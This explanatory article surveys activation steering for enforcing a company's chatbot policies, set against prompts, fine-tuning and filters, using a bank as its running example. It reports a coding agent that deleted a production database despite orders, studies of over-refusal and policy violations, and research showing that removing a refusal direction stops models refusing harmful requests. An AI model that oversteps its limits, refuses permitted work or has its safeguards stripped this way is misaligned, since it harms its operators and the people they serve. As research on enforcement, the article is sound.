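# Steering a language model's internal activations at runtime to enforce policies, compared with fine-tuning and filtering

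## What it means to steer a model at runtime

Steering means controlling a language model by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. A model's weights are the billions of values set during training, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each piece of text. Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights as they are. Researchers began working seriously on the technique in 2023, largely to study what goes on inside models and to make them more truthful or less toxic. Companies that deploy chatbots can also use it to make a chatbot follow company policy. The older methods are to write the policy into the chatbot's instructions, retrain the model, or check the text going in and out. Whether steering enforces a given rule better than these methods, and with what drawbacks, depends on how it works.

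### A bank's chatbot and its rules

A retail bank might let its website chatbot describe the bank's products, including rates, fees, terms and who can open which account, but forbid it to recommend investments. This example is slightly simplified from *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for eight invented organisations and tests chatbots against them. The rules for its financial firm allow the chatbot to give out published product details but forbid "any guidance constituting investment recommendations under securities law".

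Each such requirement is a policy rule. An allowlist rule permits a behavior, such as describing the savings accounts, and a denylist rule prohibits one, such as giving investment advice. A chatbot that tells a customer to buy the bond fund breaks the denylist rule. A chatbot that declines to state the bond fund's annual fee refuses a request that the policy allows, which is known as over-refusal.

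Neither rule has much to do with safety in the usual sense. The companies that make chat models train them to refuse help with violence or hate speech, which is off limits in almost any deployment. Recommending an index fund is generally fine, and another firm's chatbot might do it routinely. The ban is this bank's own, so the model's original training gives it little or no tendency to comply. When Choi and colleagues gave seven models organisations' rules as written instructions, the models handled at least 97 percent of plainly permitted requests correctly but properly refused only 13 to 40 percent of plainly forbidden ones. They take this as a sign that general safety training does not carry over to an organisation's own prohibitions.

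A customer's question can also involve more than one rule. If a customer asks, "What does your bond fund charge, and should I move my savings into it?", the chatbot should answer the first half and refuse the second. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had people label 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6 percent involved more than one rule. Those cases went wrong about three times as often as cases with a single rule. A control that can only make a chatbot refuse more or refuse less is poorly suited to such questions.

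### How a transformer produces a token

Most current chatbots run on transformers, neural networks that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a customer types "Which of your funds should I buy?", the model splits the question into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "buy" come to reflect that the thing to buy is a fund. The feed-forward block then works on each token's numbers separately. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on:

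*h*(next layer) = *h* + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written *h*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared memory that the blocks keep updating. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model used in early steering work, has 48 layers, and each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers, so a twenty-token question produces 960 such lists. Today's models are far larger but have the same basic design.

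After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A few hundred repetitions of this loop produce the chatbot's reply, whether it is a recommendation or a refusal.

### Four places to act

A developer can intervene in this process at the prompt, the weights or the activations, or can stand outside it with a filter.

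The easiest method is a policy prompt, which is a system prompt (text placed before the customer's question) that states the rules. The bank can write "Do not give investment advice" in a minute, but the rule is only more text for the model to take into account. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told to change nothing.

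A developer can act on the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. LoRA, a common form that uses less computing power and memory, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The bank would collect customer questions with exemplary answers, including some that correctly decline requests for advice, and training on them would produce a somewhat different model.

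To steer the model, the bank's software pauses the computation at some layer, changes the activations *h*, and runs the remaining layers on the result.

A filter is a separate check that leaves the model unchanged and blocks requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the customer. It can be as simple as a list of banned words, or it can be a second language model. Choi and colleagues, for example, gave a small language model the organisation's rules and instructed it to label each incoming question "allow" or "deny".

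Developers have other options, such as adjusting the token embeddings or the step at which the software picks a token from the probabilities, but a bank would ordinarily choose among these four. Baracaldo divides enforcement into hard and soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, as when a database checks a user's access rights and refuses the same request every time. Soft enforcement relies on a model's behaviour, which varies, so it carries no guarantee. The banned-word list is hard, while the policy prompt, fine-tuning, steering and the language-model filter are all soft. Baracaldo also accepts soft enforcement for rules that nobody can define exactly. A rule against "investment advice" is close to being one, since no list of words will catch "If I were you I'd be looking at something with a bit more growth."

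### The basic operation

The simplest form of steering is one addition:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the activation the model computed, and *v* is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length as *h*. The steering strength *α* is a single number that multiplies every entry of *v* before the addition. The remaining layers receive *h′* in place of *h*. For example, if activations had only three numbers, an *h* of (2, −1, 0.5), a *v* of (0.5, 1, 0) and an *α* of 2 would give an *h′* of (3, 1, 0.5). Setting *α* to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative *α* pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

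Every block in a transformer adds something to the residual stream. The steering vector acts like an extra block that adds the same thing whatever the input. The developer chooses the layer and the tokens at which to add it. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) steers workplace assistants towards company values by adding the vector at one layer each time the model produces a token.

Adding a fixed list of numbers in the middle of a model's computation can steer its output, rather than turn it into gibberish, because of the way models seem to store information. An activation of 1,600 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Many researchers hold that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that texts with more of some quality lie further along its direction. If there is a direction for "this reply declines to advise", moving *h* along it should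 make such a reply more likely. Developers usually estimate the direction from contrast pairs, which are matched examples that follow and break a rule. They subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other.

The size of *α* means little by itself. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a strength of 100 to make a model with 9 billion weights refuse, and 2.5 for another with 8 billion.

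### Where the method came from

Shifting a network's internal numbers to change its output predates chatbots. By 2016, researchers working on image generators could make a face smile by adding a "smile" direction to those numbers. For text, Subramani and colleagues found vectors in 2022 that made a model produce a chosen sentence, but they had to run an optimisation for each one.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes the steering vector by subtraction instead of optimisation. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", takes the difference between their activations, and adds a multiple of it while the model processes other text. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, but adding the vector changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful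 and I want to be with you forever." Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had independently arrived at something similar from a different starting point in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true answers from false ones. On LLaMA-7B, an open model of 7 billion weights, the probes identified the truth about 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote it, so the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers. Li and colleagues then shifted the activations of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) whose probes did best. In Alpaca, a chat version of LLaMA, this raised the share of truthful answers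 on a test of common misconceptions from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Stronger shifts made the model less helpful, since a model can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I have no comment". The bank will face a similar tradeoff.

Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes them. An organisation with a policy can use both. For example, it can use reading to recognise that a customer is asking for investment advice, and control to get the model to decline.

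A year after these first papers, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported the finding closest to policy enforcement. The researchers ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In each model they found one direction that largely governed refusal. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

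A denylist rule usually requires the bank's chatbot to refuse, and this vector produces refusal. But if the software adds the vector on every question, the chatbot will refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the bank's opening hours. To avoid this, conditional steering adds the vector only when a test on the activations indicates that the rule is relevant.

Later work found more than one direction involved in refusal, though the single direction is still useful. Joad and colleagues collected prompts for eleven kinds of refusal, including requests for professional advice the model is not qualified to give, and found that each kind had its own direction, some of them nearly perpendicular to one another. Yet pushing along any of them raised refusals of harmful and innocent requests together in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. *Minionese*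 (2026) summarises a 2025 result in which Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for judging a request harmful from a direction for refusing it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. A single direction therefore seems to describe the effect of steering fairly well, but not how a model represents its reasons for refusing. A bank that wants a model to refuse only requests for investment advice can't expect to get that just by finding the refusal direction for investment advice.

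### Why developers want it, and what they need first

Steering is appealing partly because it needs no training run. Turner and colleagues needed two prompts for a vector, and Li and colleagues needed a few hundred labelled examples at most. Since the model's weights don't change, the bank can also switch the rule on or off for each request. One copy of the model could serve the public with the vector added and the bank's licensed advisers without it. A developer who finds the chatbot too free with its opinions can raise the strength *α* from 2 to 2.5, whereas a prompt can only be reworded, with effects that are hard to foresee. Steering can also be combined with other controls, and Mittal and colleagues add their vectors on top of a policy prompt.

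These are reasons to try steering, but they don't show that it works reliably in deployment. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) points out that research has concentrated on building steering vectors and left open how to judge their reliability under real deployment constraints. Most experiments also use open models of a few billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The 72-billion-weight model in Arditi and colleagues' study is an exception.

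Steering also requires access to the model's internal computation, because the operator's software has to add *v* to *h* at a chosen layer. Li and colleagues therefore limit their method to systems where one has access to "internal activations and computation". With an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, the bank can run the model on machines it controls and change the residual stream however it likes. The usual interfaces to closed models such as GPT or Claude only accept and return text. Through them the bank can supply a policy prompt, filter inputs and outputs and, with some providers, order a fine-tuned version, but it cannot change activations. Unless the provider, which runs the model, steers on its behalf, the bank has to host an open-weight model or find a host that gives it access to the activations.

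## Deciding whether a policy rule can be enforced by steering

A bank with access to its model's activations still has to choose which rules to enforce by steering. A steering vector may work for a rule that requires a general habit, such as courtesy, but it is little use for rules that depend on a customer's account details or on doing things in a fixed order. The bank can sort most of its rules before building anything by asking whether the model already represents what the rule is about, whether it has the fact that decides the case, whether the rule describes a tendency or a procedure, and whether other rules will apply to the same request.

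### Does the model already represent what the rule is about?

A steering vector works by moving an activation in a direction that the later layers already respond to. If training gave the model no such direction for a concept like "unsuitable for a retail investor", subtracting the average activation for one side of the contrast pairs from the average for the other will still produce a vector, but adding it may do nothing useful.

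Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects on a few behaviours, and an average can hide losses on some questions when gains on others are large. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built a vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single trait or attitude. They applied each vector to held-out questions at seven strengths, in chat models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and measured how fast the model's preference for the target answer changed on each question as the strength increased. Steering hardly changed some behaviours. In several datasets, the vector made the target answer less likely on almost half the questions.

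Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour being steered. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", even though the researchers had shuffled the labels. Steering also tended to work poorly on the same datasets in both models, so switching models may not help when a rule is hard to enforce. Vectors carried over best to new prompts when the unsteered model behaved much as it had under the original prompts, which is a drawback for a bank that wants to change what the model normally does.

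Tan and colleagues scored a choice between two answers. Later studies scored written replies and have begun to show a pattern in which behaviours are hard to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a plain instruction in the prompt scored 87.9, but for imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. They argue that a vector can shift a disposition but can't add knowledge to an answer, so a "Marie Curie" vector changes the manner of a reply without bringing in her biography. They steered at only one layer, so some of the failures might disappear at another. Steered replies were also less relevant, averaging 44 for relevance against about 80 for prompted ones.

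*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a way to think about this. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, the belief it holds before weighing the text in front of it. Over a moderate range of strengths, the effect is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds with steering = log-odds without steering + *kα*

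Here *k* is a constant for the model and concept. The same amount of steering changes the probability of a behavior much more when the model was undecided than when the behavior was very unlikely. If *kα* is 2, for example, a reply's chance of being formal rises from 50 percent to 88 percent, but a 1 percent chance rises only to about 7 percent.

Formatting is surprisingly hard to steer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 concepts in three models of 1.7 to 3 billion weights. A reply succeeded only if it showed the concept and still answered the question coherently. In Gemma 2 2B, with vectors computed by subtracting averages, 12 percent of replies succeeded for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, 30 percent for manner, such as formality or hedging, and 27 percent for personas, topics and overall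 framing. These rates are low partly because they pool every strength tried, including many far too weak or too strong. But in all three models, surface features succeeded at most about half as often as the rest.

One way to judge in advance whether steering suits a rule is a check proposed in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which needs no training. The check feeds the activation at an intermediate layer straight into the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, and counts how often the right answer gets the highest probability. Across 24 simple concepts in five models of up to 8 billion weights, the score at the best layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Which continent a place belongs to scored about 0.7 and steered well. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and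 steering had little effect on them.

Billa distinguishes three situations. If a concept is missing from the activations, no steering method can work. If it is present in a form that the final step can't use directly, subtracting averages fails, but a more elaborate method might succeed. If it already lines up with the output, the simple vector works. The second situation can mislead a bank. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network recovered the answers to geography questions from the activations every time, while the check did so only 28 percent of the time. So even if a probe reliably detects talk of investments, a vector may not change what the model says about them.

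The check has only been tried on one-token answers, which a behaviour like "gives investment advice" doesn't have. It also lost its predictive power when Billa compared five concepts whose questions differed in format. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2026), offers a more general test, based on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the vector. Bas and Novak found no link between separation and success (a correlation of −0.05), but they measured separation as the distance between the two groups' averages. Braun's measure also accounts for how widely each group spreads, which may explain the disagreement. A bank could collect some contrast pairs for a rule before going further, and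 would have reason to stop if their directions varied widely.

### Can the model see the fact that decides the case?

A model may understand a rule but lack a fact it needs to apply it. Wu and Gong (2026) built a test for this problem in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In one case, a user asks a workplace assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see. This restriction is recorded in company records that the assistant doesn't have, and neither the file's name nor the folder listing reveals it.

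The test has 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe cases in which similar actions are allowed. Wu and Gong ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models that were current in early 2026, and people reviewed all 600 runs. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The system prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the count, and the cases were written to catch this failure. The figures therefore don't measure how often it happens in an ordinary office.

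Adding the company's general rules to the prompt, still without the facts about particular files and people, cut violations in the risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. With the rules added, violation rates ranged from 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. The rules didn't specify which file was off limits, so some of the improvement presumably came from general caution. Wu and Gong counted only violations in the safe cases, so a model passed even if it needlessly declined a permitted request, and their results don't show how often caution caused that.

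Wu and Gong didn't test steering, but it can't fill the gap, because a model computes its activations from the text it has been given. Suppose two of the bank's customers each type "Please send $3,000 to my landlord", and one has a daily limit of $5,000 and the other a limit of $1,000. If the model is given the same text for both customers, with neither limit in it, it computes the same *h* for both. The steered activation *h* + *αv* and the probability of every possible reply are then also the same. Raising *α* can make the model refuse more often, but it can't make the model more likely to refuse the second customer than the first.

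Conditional steering has the same problem because its test reads the same activations. If the bank's software looked up each customer's limit and added the vector only when a request exceeded it, the lookup would be enforcing the rule, and the software could simply block the transfer instead. A more capable model would also need a way to look up the limit.

### Is the rule a tendency or a procedure?

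"Be courteous" describes how every reply should sound. "Verify the customer's identity before changing the account" requires steps in a certain order, so whether the chatbot complied depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. One way to distinguish these two kinds of rule is to ask whether a reviewer could judge compliance from a single reply. If the reviewer needs the whole conversation and a log of the chatbot's actions, the rule is a procedure.

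*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows that enforcing a procedure can require an elaborate system. The system converts a company's written policy into a workflow graph. The nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting consent, and the links give the permitted order. Each time the customer writes, a second language model called the verifier reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step and tells the chatbot to do it. Ordinary code tracks progress through the graph. If the chatbot tries to change an account too early, the software blocks that first attempt and calls the verifier again.

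They tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with GPT-5.4 as both chatbot and verifier. The main score, PASS^4, is the share of tasks the chatbot gets right on all four attempts. It rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on average. The telecom tasks improved most, from 0.19 to 0.61, and the retail tasks hardly changed. About 54 percent of the telecom policy's requirements must be met in a particular order, compared with less than 5 percent for the other two companies. Order can't fully explain the gains, though, because the airline score also rose, from 0.46 to 0.62.

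Simpler arrangements did much worse. A checker that looked only at proposed account changes scored 0.20 on the telecom tasks, almost the same as no checker, because a chatbot can skip the diagnosis long before it proposes a change. Putting the workflow graph in the chatbot's own prompt, without the verifier, didn't improve its score on permitted changes for any of the three companies, and lowered it from 0.56 to 0.31 for the retailer.

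A fixed steering vector gives the model even less information than the graph in the prompt, and it keeps no record of what the chatbot has already done. A vector that makes the model more likely to ask for identification will also make it more likely to ask a customer who has just provided it. Kang and colleagues didn't test steering, so this is an inference from how the method works, but the problem seems hard to avoid without adding something that tracks the conversation. Even their system failed at least one attempt in four on 39 percent of telecom tasks, and they describe it as an aid and "not a guarantee".

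### Do several rules meet in one request?

A rule that passes the first three tests can still cause trouble when it applies alongside other rules. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often rules overlap in a sample of real chatbot traffic, also sorted 14,309 clauses from the policies of 300 invented companies into six categories by their effect. The examples below apply these categories to the bank.

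| Effect | Example at the bank | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Explain how a savings account works | 13.7% |
| Prohibit | Recommend no investments | 43.2% |
| Require a gate | Verify identity before discussing an account | 15.5% |
| Disclose | Give the fund's annual fee | 15.1% |
| Withhold | Keep internal credit scores private | 0.5% |
| Route | Pass suspected fraud to a human | 11.0% |

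The remaining 1.1 percent fit none of the six. Gates and routes are procedures and make up about a quarter of the clauses, so steering may be unable to enforce a good part of a typical policy.

Liu and colleagues then wrote 900 questions that each involved two or more rules and tested nine large commercial and open models on them, with the company's policy in the prompt. The models mishandled 33.1 percent. Five of the models also answered single-rule versions of the questions, and their error rate was 3 percent on those and 31 percent on the combined ones. Questions that involved several rules without a conflict caused almost no errors, so the number of rules wasn't the problem. The researchers had chosen the combined questions to be difficult, and in their real traffic the error rate on combined questions was only about three times the single-rule rate.

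In most of the failures, the chatbot either gave the customer everything, including what it should have withheld, or withheld everything. Seven of the nine models did worst on questions with a gate, a check that had to come before the answer.

Steering could enforce several rules at once by adding a vector for each, but the vectors may interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones and found that "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so they point partly in opposite directions. If the two vectors have the same length, adding both at full strength moves the activation only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of the intended distance towards "concise". "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both moves the activation too far towards each. This interference may be manageable. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found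 that simply adding two or three vectors worked reliably once each had a suitable layer and strength, though earlier studies had mixed results.

Those experiments combined qualities that hold throughout a reply, such as its language or tone. The bank has a harder problem when a customer asks both what the bond fund charges and whether to buy it. A vector strong enough to stop the model from answering the second question is also active while the model answers the first. The software could switch the vector on partway through the reply, but a separate mechanism would have to determine when to do so.

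### Sorting the bank's rules

The table applies the four questions to six rules that the bank might set for its chatbot.

| Rule | What the bank requires | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Be formal and courteous | Suited |
| No investment advice | Never recommend an investment | Partly suited |
| Mandatory disclosure | Mention the risk of loss when describing an investment product | Partly suited |
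| Output format | Use exactly three bullet points | Unsuited |
| Identity check | Verify the customer before any transfer | Unsuited |
| Customer-specific limits | Make no transfer above the customer's daily limit | Unsuited |

Tone is the clearest case for steering. It applies to the whole reply, needs no outside facts and involves no steps. Fan and colleagues give a consistently formal tone as an example of something easy to steer, and the manner group did best in most of their tests.

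The ban on investment advice is a more mixed case for steering. The customer's words usually show what they want, and a steering vector can make the model refuse. But the bank would need to apply the vector selectively so that the model still answers legitimate requests, and questions that mix fees with advice would remain difficult. The bank's definition of advice also comes from securities law, while the model's comes from ordinary text, and the two may classify a sentence like "many people your age choose the growth fund" differently. Testing contrast pairs written close to the legal line would show whether the model's activations differ between advice and permitted statements.

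Steering could make the chatbot mention risk more often, since explicit warnings, like tone, are fairly steerable. But a mandatory disclosure has to appear every time. If the regulator prescribes the wording, software can add it to the reply, and the only thing left to decide is which replies need it.

The evidence is against using steering to enforce output format. Fan and colleagues list "exactly 3 bullet points" among the targets that seem impossible to steer. Bas and Novak got double spacing to work with steering, but steering for capital letters often gave worse results than prompting. A few lines of code can instead count the bullet points and rerun the model if the count is wrong.

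The identity check is a procedure, and the chatbot's tendency to ask for identification does not show that the customer has passed it. The transfer limit depends on a number in the bank's records. Even if the software puts that number in the prompt, the payment system should compare it with the amount requested, because it can refuse the transfer whatever the chatbot has said.

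## Building the steering vector and setting its strength

Of the bank's six rules, the ban on investment advice is the best example to work through, because the chatbot has to change its answers to some questions and leave the rest unchanged. The developer turns the rule into contrast pairs, records the model's activations on them and computes a steering vector. The developer then chooses the layer and tokens, sets the strength, which is usually the hardest step, and checks that the chatbot still writes sensibly.

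### Writing the contrast pairs

Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's keeps every consistent difference between the groups, including differences unrelated to the rule. If all the compliant answers are short and formal and the others are long and chatty, the vector will also push the chatbot towards short, formal answers. The two answers in a pair should therefore differ only in compliance.

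For the question "Should I move my savings into the bond fund?", a compliant answer might be "I can't say whether you should buy it, but I can explain how the fund works." The non-compliant answer paired with it would be "Yes, you should buy it, and I can explain how the fund works." The developer writes such pairs for dozens of questions so that the average isn't specific to bond funds. Fan and colleagues used 50 examples on each side.

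Another approach is to pair requests instead of answers. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a model on a plain request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and on the same request with an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. The difference between the two activations represents the instruction. The bank could do this without writing any answers, by adding "Do not recommend any investment" to half of its questions. But Choi and colleagues found that models given an organisation's written rules still broke most of the prohibitions, and a vector made from an instruction the model tends to ignore may not work much better than the instruction itself.

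The pairs should also show the chatbot doing its job rather than describing itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of computing vectors on four open models. A model's self-reported appetite for risk and the risks it took in a task depended on largely separate directions. So a vector built from "I never give investment advice" and "I often give investment advice" might mainly change what the chatbot says when a customer asks about its rules.

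Synthetic examples can produce a better steering vector than a model's own output. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights to stop it from getting stuck in loops. *A Closer Look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current activation. Astra had computed the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This direction worked substantially better than one computed from Qwen's real answers, perhaps because short texts contain less irrelevant variation. However, this result covers only one behaviour in one very small model.

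### Using the model's own training data

The examples that taught a model to refuse might be the best ones for finding its refusal direction. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genesis Steering* on Tülu-3-8B, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. They made one vector from each of seven safety datasets, three of which came from Tülu's own training, using 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers per vector.

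Each vector's score was how often it could make the model refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one, counting only requests where the model didn't already do so. The three vectors from Tülu's own data averaged 0.96 out of 1, and the four from outside data averaged 0.89. But one very low score, 0.73, pulls down the outside average, and the vector from another outside dataset, HH-RLHF, scored higher than two of Tülu's three.

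The researchers also tried the seven datasets on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of them. The same three datasets ranked highest, in the same order, so some of their advantage probably comes from good examples, whether or not the model has trained on them. The scoring was also generous, since a vector got credit for a request if any of the strengths tried on it worked.

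Most developers don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues tried to identify it with membership inference, a set of techniques for estimating whether a model was trained on a given text. On Tülu, vectors built from the texts judged most likely to be training data performed about as well as vectors built from random subsets of the same size. On Llama, they performed worse than the random ones. A more basic problem for the bank is that a general-purpose model's training data probably contains nothing about the bank's own ban on advice.

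### Computing the vector

The developer runs every example through the model and saves the activation at one token, usually the last, for each layer under consideration. The last token is a sensible choice because its activation can draw on everything before it. The standard calculation, difference-in-means, is then

*v* = average activation for compliant answers − average activation for non-compliant answers

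Suppose again that activations have only three numbers. If the compliant answers average (2, 1, 0) and the non-compliant ones average (0, 1, 1), then

*v* = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The middle number is the same in both groups, so it drops out. If the chatbot is now answering a new question and the activation at this layer is (1, 1, 1), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 gives

*h′* = (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0.5)

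In a common variant, the developer subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Zou and colleagues used this method in *Representation Engineering*. The analysis doesn't determine which way along that direction leads to compliance, so the developer has to work that out separately.

Averaging and principal component analysis can produce very different vectors. Suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 0, −1), (2, 3, −1) and (2, −3, −1). Their average is (2, 0, −1), because the 3 and the −3 cancel. Principal component analysis returns (0, 1, 0), because the middle number varies most. If that number reflects the length of the answer, the developer has built a vector for length. Averaging handles this kind of noise better, but the result still includes any irrelevant difference that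 goes in the same direction in every pair.

One check that takes little compute is to put the vector through the model's final step and see which tokens it makes more likely. In Stolfo and colleagues' tests, the top tokens for the JSON vector included curly brackets and the word "json", while those for the vector for answering in Urdu included "Islam" and "Pakistan". They took these as a sign that the vectors had captured the right instructions. Judging by its tokens, the Urdu vector might also bring in subjects associated with the language, which would seem odd to a customer asking about a savings account.

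### Taking a vector from a single neuron

The model already contains many possible steering vectors. Its feed-forward blocks contain thousands of neurons, each with a fixed output vector. When text activates a neuron, the model multiplies that vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. This is the same operation as steering, except that the context determines the strength.

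In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these output vectors to steer open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most and what it added to the output. The method needs no labelled examples or training, and it steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

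Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that it makes more sense to look at what a neuron adds rather than what it responds to. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

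For the bank, this makes it easy to look for a neuron that adds something like "consult a professional". But there may not be a neuron for a rule as specific as the bank's, and contrast pairs would still be useful for testing whichever neuron the developer picks.

### Training the vector

A developer can also find a vector by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a model's weights. The weights stay frozen, and only the numbers in *v* change. Starting from a random *v*, the software adds *αv* to the activations while the model processes a customer's question and an exemplary answer. It then calculates

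loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens)

The loss is low when the steered model gives the exemplary answer a high probability. For each example, the software calculates how a small change in each entry of *v* would affect the loss, then adjusts the entries to reduce it. Another version of the loss uses contrast pairs and favours the compliant answer in each pair over the other.

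Trained vectors do considerably better than difference-in-means vectors on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of these makes the overall score zero. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports trained vectors that scored 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.82 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 for difference-in-means, figures it cites from earlier work. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can bring something up, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so its scores are weaker evidence about prohibitions like the bank's.

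Earlier researchers trained only the direction and chose the strength afterwards, by generating hundreds of answers for each vector at different strengths. When they fixed the strength at 1 during training, the result was almost useless, scoring 0.07 on Gemma 2 2B. Bao and colleagues train the strength *α* and the direction *v* together. Joint training can easily become unstable because only the product *αv* affects the model, so changing either one alters the effect of changing the other.

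Their solution bases the starting values on *n*, the length of an activation. Each entry of *v* starts at a size of around 1/√*n*, and *α* starts at a multiple of √*n*, so the entries of *αv* start at about the same size in small and large models. The two learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, scale in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, *n* is 2,304, so *α* starts at a multiple of 48. The developer still has to find good values for the multiple and the learning rates once for each layer of a model, but can then reuse them for every later vector.

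Training a vector takes more computation than averaging, but not many more examples. Bao and colleagues used 72 for each concept. Starting with difference-in-means probably makes sense for the bank because it takes minutes. The bank could then train a vector if the averaged one doesn't work well enough.

### Choosing the layer

The usual way to choose a layer is to try several. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector at each candidate layer, tested it on questions they had set aside, and kept the layer that worked best, excluding any that damaged the writing. If no layer improved on the unsteered model, they didn't steer, which is a good rule for the bank to adopt.

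The best layers tend to be near the middle of the model. Bao and colleagues steered at layer 32 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, and Bodin and colleagues at layer 16 of the 32 in their models. This may be because the early layers don't yet represent what the customer is asking, while a change near the end has few layers left to affect.

### Choosing the tokens

Many systems add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, which maintains its effect through a long reply. Stolfo and colleagues did this because models tend to drift from their instructions as they write. But adding the vector everywhere also changes the activations that produce every number, name and comma in the answer.

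Bao and colleagues instead add the vector at only a few tokens of the prompt. The steering can still affect the whole answer because the model stores the results of its attention calculations for each prompt token and reuses them to generate each new token. They compared several placements on ten concepts, and the table gives the best AxBench score for each.

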